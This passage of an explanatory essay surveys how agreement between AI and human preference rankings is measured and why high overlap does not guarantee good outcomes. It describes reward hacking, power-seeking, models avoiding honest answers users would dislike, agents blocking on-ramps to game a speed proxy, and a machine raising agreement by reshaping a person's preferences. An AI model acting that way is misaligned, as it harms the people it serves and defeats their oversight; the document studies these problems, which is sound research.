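| Tie all objects that form a cycle | 0.14 | 0.01 | 170.7 | 176.9 |
| Rate each object separately | 0.67 | 0.54 | 191.6 | 182.1 |

The first method has the best overlap and the worst distance, and the second has the reverse. Google's Gemini showed the same pattern, with an overlap of 0.84 under the first method. The second method's short distances don't necessarily show close agreement. With Llama 2, it tied all 40 objects in nearly every situation, yet the distance was only 176.9, close to the best result for any model, 167.4. An assistant that ranks every object equally would therefore score almost as well by distance as the best one, even though its rankings wouldn't help a driver choose between objects.

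Other comparisons use language models to simulate the people. Mazeika and colleagues had one model imitate American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The correlation between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98. The lowest correlation, between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump, was 0.13, so every pair was positively correlated.

Mazeika and colleagues also simulated a citizens' assembly, in which a Llama model played six citizens for each question, with profiles from US census data. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions, and on 90.6% after they trained it on the assembly's answers to other questions. On tau's scale, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.81. Because a model played all the citizens, these figures measure agreement between two language models. Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment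 a proof of concept.

### The limit that noise sets

People asked the same question twice don't always give the same answer, so even a perfect copy of someone's preferences would not match all their answers. Suppose each recorded utility is a true value plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to the true values and to one another. An agent's *reliability* is the share of the variance in their recorded utilities that comes from the true values. It is also the correlation we would expect between two separate measurements of the same agent. Errors widen the spread of each agent's utilities without making the two agents vary together any more than before, so

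observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If a person's reliability is 0.8 and a model's is 0.7, perfect agreement would show up as a correlation of about 0.75.

We can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the answer depends heavily on the reliabilities. With the same two values, an observed correlation of 0.71, as in *UtilityBench*, would imply a true one of about 0.95. If both reliabilities were 0.95, it would imply only 0.75. (The formula is only approximate for Spearman's rho.)

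An average of several judgements is more reliable than a single judgement. If one judgement has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten such judgements has a reliability of 0.81. This fits the finding in *UtilityBench* that people and models agreed more as the researchers pooled more judgements from either group. But pooling also hides real differences between the 25 people. A model can therefore agree closely with the combined ranking but less closely with each person's own ranking.

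Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral choices vary. Participants read about two imaginary patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, including six that came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions within a period of up to two weeks.

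On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If each departure is an independent slip, we can calculate the highest agreement anyone could reach with them. The numbers in brackets are on tau's scale.

| How often a person departs from their usual answer | Match with a system that always gives that usual answer | Match with the same person on another occasion |
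|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% (0.88) | 89% (0.77) |
| 20% | 80% (0.60) | 68% (0.36) |

The last column gives the person's reliability, and the middle column is its square root, as the formula predicts for a system with no noise of its own. On the hardest choices, a system that matches someone 80% of the time may therefore already have their preferences exactly right, and it would match them more often than their own repeated answers match each other.

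Some of the variation probably came from changes in people's preferences rather than noise. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent. For the least consistent group, a network trained on one session also usually became less accurate as the choices it had to predict came later. Independent slips would lower accuracy from the start but wouldn't make it keep falling.

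Other participants came to rely more on the features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues say tiredness or clearer thinking could explain this. The correction for noise is appropriate for lapses of attention. But if someone has changed their mind, the correction treats two different rankings as noisy copies of one and overstates how well a system agrees with either.

A model's measured reliability also depends on what counts as asking the same question again. GPT-4o's average utilities correlated above 0.99 across runs in which Mazeika and colleagues changed only how random its answers were. Changing the answer format, as Khan and colleagues did, can give a much lower reliability, which raises the corrected agreement with people. Anyone who reports a corrected figure should therefore also report the raw one. The correction also fails if people and models make the same errors,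 such as favouring the first option, because shared errors raise the observed correlation.

### The researchers' choice of outcomes

All these figures also depend on which outcomes are ranked. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start on the one it chose. When the tasks were questions in ten categories, the median rho between two models' rankings of the categories was about 0.79. When the tasks were pieces of professional work from nine industries, rho was typically 0.5 to 0.6, and for several pairs of models it was near zero or slightly negative.

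One of the ten categories may account for part of the difference. Wang and colleagues created this "leisure" category by letting the models write whatever they liked, then making up questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model liked it best, and the models generally disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. If two models rank the same category first and the other nine at random, the expected rho is 0.27. If they also rank the same two categories last, in either order, and the other seven at random, the expected rho is 0.65. The 0.79 is therefore compatible with little agreement about the categories in between.

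A list like Mazeika and colleagues' can also raise the measured agreement between models and people, because almost everyone would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth. Their separate list of 150 US policies is a harder test, because people disagree about many of them.

Filtering out difficult cases can also exaggerate agreement between people and models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and arranges versions of each in seven steps from worse to better. It keeps a series only if a judge model puts it in the intended order at least 95% of the time. This filter suits a test of whether a model contradicts itself, because that test needs a clear right order. In a comparison of people with models, it would remove the cases they are most likely to see differently.

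### From answers to actions

A model may agree with people about which outcome is better and still not act on that ranking. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios, and treats those choices as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the models were still only describing what they would do. They therefore had the models choose tasks and then carry them out.

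Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' stated rankings predict their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The small model trained on the simulated assembly did so 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Training raised its stated agreement with the assembly by 17 percentage points, but its stated ranking still didn't predict most of its open-ended answers.

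Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects the quality of its work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the main test, they told the model in the prompt that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low, and a panel of language models picked the better entry without being told which was which. The table includes three further tests in which they changed other parts of the prompt.

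| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort, no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. A plea for effort improved the work, and an imaginary harmful cause made it worse, which suggests that the models were not already doing their best and did not ignore prizes just because they were imaginary. The models' rankings predicted their choices well but did not detectably motivate them to write better.

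Rankings may still affect actions. Choosing between two outcomes is different from working harder to bring one about, and users may want an assistant that always does its best work. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

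Agreement between models also seems weaker in their behavior than in their stated values. According to Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed almost perfectly in their stated values, much more than people did, but often behaved differently from what those values would suggest.

In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the person asking would probably not want to hear. A survey of stated values could easily miss this, since a model can rank honesty highly and still choose another question whenever it has the option. To find out whether users would make the same choices, researchers would have to give people the same pairs of questions and ask which one in each pair they would want the model to answer.

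## What overlap implies for alignment

A high score on one of these measures can look like good news about a machine. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The machine's ranking of outcomes largely agrees with the person's.
2. The machine brings about the outcome it ranks highest.
3. Therefore the result is good for the person.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about all the outcomes, but the person gets only the one that the machine picks.

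### A thousand outcomes

Suppose Ann ranks 1,000 outcomes without ties. Machine M has the same ranking, except that it puts her worst outcome first. Machine N shares her favourite but ranks the other 999 outcomes in reverse.

| | Machine M | Machine N |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs, out of 499,500 | 999 | 498,501 |
| Kendall's tau with Ann | 0.996 | −0.996 |
| Choice from all 1,000 outcomes | Ann's worst | Ann's best |
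| Menus with a different choice from Ann's | 50% | 50% |

The last row gives the top-difference measure as a share of its maximum, which is also about the same for both machines. M chooses differently from Ann whenever her worst outcome is on the menu, and N chooses differently from her whenever her favourite is missing. A random menu omits any given outcome half the time, so both shares are about one half.

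Random testing would probably miss the problem with M. If Ann compares M's answers with her own on 100 random pairs, there is an 82% chance that none of the pairs includes her worst outcome.

The argument therefore needs another premise. It could be a limit on how much Ann can lose from any of the machine's choices, evidence that the two rankings agree about the outcomes the machine will reach, or a limit on what the machine can do.

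### A limit on the loss

Suppose Ann's utilities u and the machine's utilities v are on the same scale and never differ by more than ε. If Ann's favourite is x and the machine picks y, then

u(y) ≥ v(y) − ε ≥ v(x) − ε ≥ u(x) − 2ε

so she loses at most 2ε. The STARC distances between reward functions give a similar guarantee for policies.

The limit has to hold for every outcome, because the average error can be small even when one error is very large. If Ann's utilities and M's both fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, they can differ by only 0.002 on average even though M would choose Ann's worst outcome over her best, a loss of 1 for Ann.

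Averages cause the same problem in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies machines that learn a wrong goal because it nearly always led to the right behaviour in training. Suppose the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in one training task out of 1,000, and failing that task lowers the machine's score on it by 1. A machine with the wrong goal then has an average score only 0.001 below the best possible, so training that maximises the average may never correct the goal. The paper proves that training to minimise the worst-case regret avoids this failure, even if the resulting policy is only approximately optimal.

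### Proxies that are safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when a stronger guarantee holds, namely that a machine can pursue a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true reward function, with no risk that a higher proxy reward means a lower true one. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

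In one example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner prefers the latter. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences, even though it ignores the kitchen.

That changes if the robot can randomise. The owner would rather have a clean kitchen for certain than a 50% chance of a clean attic, but the proxy ranks these the other way round.

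Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the machine can choose from all policies, including those that randomise, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is short for policies that can begin with a coin toss:

1. Suppose there are no reversed pairs and neither function gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is best under both functions, and some policy is worst under both.
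2. Put both functions on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best.
3. Suppose some policy is worth 0.6 under the true function and 0.4 under the proxy. Compare it with tossing a fair coin and following the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, which is worth 0.5 under both functions.
4. The true function ranks the coin toss below the other policy, and the proxy ranks it above. That is a reversed pair, which contradicts the first step.

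We can derive the same contradiction for any other gap with a suitably biased coin, so every policy must have the same value under both functions. Ann and Dee disagreed about a coin toss in the same way.

The theorem also covers policies that depend only on the current state, though the proof is harder. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, does not help either.

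Skalse and colleagues found that for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward function does nor gives them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that this theorem needs, which is that the policies, described by how often they take each action in each state, must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, every reward function either ranks the policies in order along the line, in one direction or the other, or gives them all the same value. Two functions that rank the policies differently are then exact opposites, unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

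The same paper shows that a similar problem affects the argument's second premise. Even a machine with the right reward function can rank policies wrongly if it is wrong about how its environment works. The paper proves that reversed pairs are again almost unavoidable when the machine can choose from a large set of policies. It then derives how far ahead a machine can plan while still meeting a weaker standard.

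Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires full agreement because it forbids every reversal, however small. If a policy is worth 0.600 under the true function and 0.598 under the proxy, there is a reversed pair, but switching from the policy to the coin toss that the proxy ranks higher loses less than 0.002 of true value. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of no loss, but not a guarantee that losses will be small.

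Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size. They also note that some reversals are harmless in practice. A machine that is learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function would give such a policy a low score. They still conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and recommend that developers check the resulting policies before using them.

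### Small errors and large regret

Developers usually judge a learned reward function by its average accuracy on a dataset. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show why this can mislead. They study reward functions fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. As the number of choices grows, the error of the usual estimate shrinks towards zero if it is measured on the kinds of comparison in the data.

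For any number of choices above one, a machine that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward will in some cases lose at least 0.1 on average. The estimate can be far too high for an answer that the data barely cover, and picking the highest estimate tends to select such answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that a machine can avoid this by lowering its estimates for answers with little data behind them. If the data cover good answers well enough, its loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices.

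A reward model's share of correctly ordered pairs, which is tau on another scale, doesn't show how useful the model is for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a more accurate reward model can raise the true reward much more slowly than training with a less accurate one. This happens when the more accurate model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the language model produces at the start of training, which leaves little difference in reward to learn from.

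How much an error matters also depends on how hard the machine optimises. Developers often train language models to earn a high reward while penalising them for moving away from a starting policy. The best policy under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

e^(v/β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here v is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose M starts by picking each of the 1,000 outcomes with equal probability, and the utilities again fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.

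| Weight of the penalty (β) | Chance of Ann's worst outcome | Ann's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| So large that M never changes | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 0.37 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0 |

Tau is 0.996 in every row. Some optimisation helps Ann, because nearly everything M ranks high is good for her. With a very small penalty, M settles on its top-ranked outcome and Ann loses all her gains. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in real training runs, where the true reward rises and then collapses while the proxy reward keeps rising.

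We can therefore repair the argument by measuring agreement on the outcomes that the trained machine will reach. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) weights errors in this way and derives a limit on regret from the weighted error. But the weights change as the machine learns. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model learns from one policy's answers and then scores those of another, which moves further from the first during training. The paper's method is to keep retraining the reward model on reweighted data, which improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks.

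### Correlation and how far the machine moves

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, combine a measure of overlap with a measure of how far training has moved the machine. They start from the correlation r between proxy and true reward, calculated over the situations and actions that come up under a starting policy. If r is above zero, then for any new policy

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

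Both gains are relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. To calculate it, we divide the new probability of each pair of situation and action by its old probability, subtract 1, and average the results under the new policy.

For Ann and M, r is 0.994. The formula guarantees Ann an average utility of at least 0.84 when β is 0.1 and at least 0.77 when β is 0.01. When β is 0.001, the guarantee drops to 0.32, below the 0.50 she started with, and without a penalty there is no guarantee. A high correlation therefore supports a conclusion about results, as long as we also know how far the machine has moved.

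Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on χ² in several simulated tasks. In one, autonomous cars help manage traffic, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. In another, a machine gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on saving money. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for the first two tasks.

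| Policy | Traffic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Trained on the proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

These results use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not observe in practice. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward also came from another, larger reward model rather than from people.

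Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if it is worse than the starting policy, so their standard for avoiding reward hacking is easier to meet than Skalse and colleagues'. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected version meets this standard.

The guarantee holds only if the new policy does nothing that the starting policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies against the worst reward function consistent with a given correlation. In every environment they tried, their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But they too find that the correlation does not limit how bad outcomes can be in situations the starting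 policy never reaches.

Ann may have no ranking for those outcomes. Vinding argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that no human mind contains preferences over more than a tiny fraction of the states and choices an agent is likely to face in future. If so, agreement is undefined for most of what a very capable machine could bring about, and we can't learn anything about those outcomes from a high score on the rest.

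### Limits on what the machine can do

A person's goals usually have many parts, and a machine's goal may leave some out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the community's well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose none of the amounts can fall below zero, and the machine maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement.

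| | Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Total for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. The system then goes past the point that is best for the designer, because its goal gives it no reason to stop there.

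Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every feature its goal omits ends up at its minimum. They also give conditions under which a low enough minimum can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. The main one is that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each feature brings diminishing returns.

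A goal that omits something a person values can still overlap closely with that person's goal. Suppose the person values the sum of 100 features that vary independently and by the same amount. A goal that leaves out one of them has a correlation of 0.995 with the person's utilities, but the theorem still applies to it.

One solution is for the machine to leave the features omitted from its goal exactly as they are. Anything it does that advances its goal then also benefits the person, but it is hard to design a machine that avoids affecting a long and partly unknown list of things. Another solution is to update the goal regularly so that it includes the features that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

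We could also make the machine optimise less hard. Skalse and colleagues mention *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top share of their options instead of taking the best one. If M picks at random from its top 100 outcomes, the chance that Ann gets her worst outcome falls from 100% to 1%. But N's top 100 are Ann's favourite and her 99 worst, so picking at random from them would give her one of her 99 worst outcomes 99% of the time. Weaker optimisation helps when a ranking is mostly right with a few bad errors near the top, so we need to know that this is true of the ranking before we rely on weaker optimisation.

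A machine's power can also be a reason to use it. If Ann's own options are all in the bottom half of her ranking, she does better with a machine that can reach every outcome and picks her 300th favourite. But the same reach can make things much worse if it includes terrible outcomes that the machine ranks highly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that it can be rational to delegate to a misaligned agent in a particular context, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

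### Unrelated rankings

A machine whose ranking doesn't resemble Ann's is more likely to be indifferent to her interests than opposed to them. Suppose we draw its utilities for n outcomes at random, so that the arrow representing its preferences is equally likely to point in any direction. The arrow has n − 1 dimensions to point in, because adding a constant to all the utilities makes no difference. If we draw n − 1 axes at right angles, with Ann's arrow along one of them, the squares of the machine's correlations with the axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so the average squared correlation with Ann is

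1/(n − 1)

The correlation between two random rankings of n outcomes, positive or negative, is typically about 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.5 for five outcomes, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.001 for a million. Kendall's tau behaves similarly, and for 1,000 outcomes it is within about 0.04 of zero 95% of the time. Exact opposition is as unlikely as exact agreement. Real machines' rankings aren't random, and language models in particular learn from what people have written, so their rankings can be much closer to people's. Without some such connection, though, we should expect a machine's goals to be unrelated to ours rather than opposed to them.

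A machine whose goals are unrelated to Ann's can still do her great harm. If it picks from 1,000 outcomes, she in effect gets one at random. If she already has her 20th favourite, there is a 98% chance that she ends up worse off, compared with 100% if the machine's ranking were the reverse of hers. The reversed ranking would also give her the worst outcome instead of an average one, but an average outcome may still be very bad for her. Most ways of rearranging the physical world would not keep a person alive, so people who are alive and well have a lot to lose from a random choice.

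Agents with unrelated final goals may also want the same things along the way. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli cite an earlier result that, when an agent can observe its whole environment, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent alive and its options open. Money, land and computers are useful for many purposes, and one agent often can't use them while another does.

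In simulations that the researcher Edouard Harris describes, agents whose final goals didn't compete still tended to compete over the states that would help them reach those goals. Harris considers the setup a useful model of the long run, in which AI has a large advantage over people, but not of the transition to it. If the result holds more widely, two agents' rankings of final outcomes can be uncorrelated while their rankings of intermediate states are opposed, and a measure calculated only on final outcomes would miss the conflict.

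### When a different ranking helps

The argument also assumes that the machine makes the choice. When a person makes the final choice and sometimes makes mistakes, a machine that ranks the outcomes differently from the person can be more useful than one that ranks them the same way. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, give the example of an app that shows a driver, Alice, two of three routes. Her true ranking of the routes is x, y, z, and only x is of any value to her, but 10% of the time she mistakes y for the best route.

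| The app's ranking | Tau with Alice's true ranking | Routes the app shows | How often Alice picks x |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | – | x, y, z | 90% |
| x, y, z | 1 | x, y | 90% |
| x, z, y | 1/3 | x, z | 100% |

The app that shares Alice's ranking shows her the two routes she confuses, while the other app removes the worse of the two. More generally, Song and colleagues find that a misaligned tool can help if its mistakes differ from the person's and are not too harmful. Both apps here rank x first, but an app that ranked the routes y, z, x would never show Alice x, the best route.

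The benefit depends on the app always showing its own top two. An app with exactly Alice's ranking could do just as well if it knew about her mistakes and so left out y. A helpful tool therefore seems to need a model of the person's errors rather than different values. Where designers can't build such a model, a tool that makes different mistakes may be the best they can offer.

Song and colleagues also consider a tool with many users who disagree with one another. Such a tool can always maximise the users' total utility without randomness in its ranking, but in some cases only a tool with some randomness leaves every type of user better off than they would be alone.

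### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the aim of matching a machine's preferences to a person's for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh one value against another. But they think it fails for an assistant that helps someone with all kinds of things over a long time. People's preferences change, and not only because they learn more. Preferences also depend on social norms, some of which are oppressive. And people sometimes want things that nobody should help them get, such as harming another person out of anger.

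Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards for a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would help the person make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and it might refuse to harm others. They argue that much current training already works this way. Developers typically ask people which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to receive, so people's judgments are evidence about a standard.

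Someone who measures overlap can accept much of this. The measures work for any two rankings, so we can compare a machine's ranking with the one a standard implies instead of with a user's. An outcome can include how it came about, such as whether the assistant lied, so the standard can also cover conduct. If the standard leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, we can use the methods for incomplete rankings.

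This reply is less convincing when preferences change. A machine can increase its overlap with a person by changing the person's ranking instead of its own. If years of conversation with M lead Ann to move her worst outcome to the top of her ranking, tau rises from 0.996 to 1. We could prevent this by comparing the machine with her original ranking, but then it would score lower for respecting what she has learned since. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. A distance between rankings can't separate them, because persuasion and manipulation can leave Ann with the same ranking.
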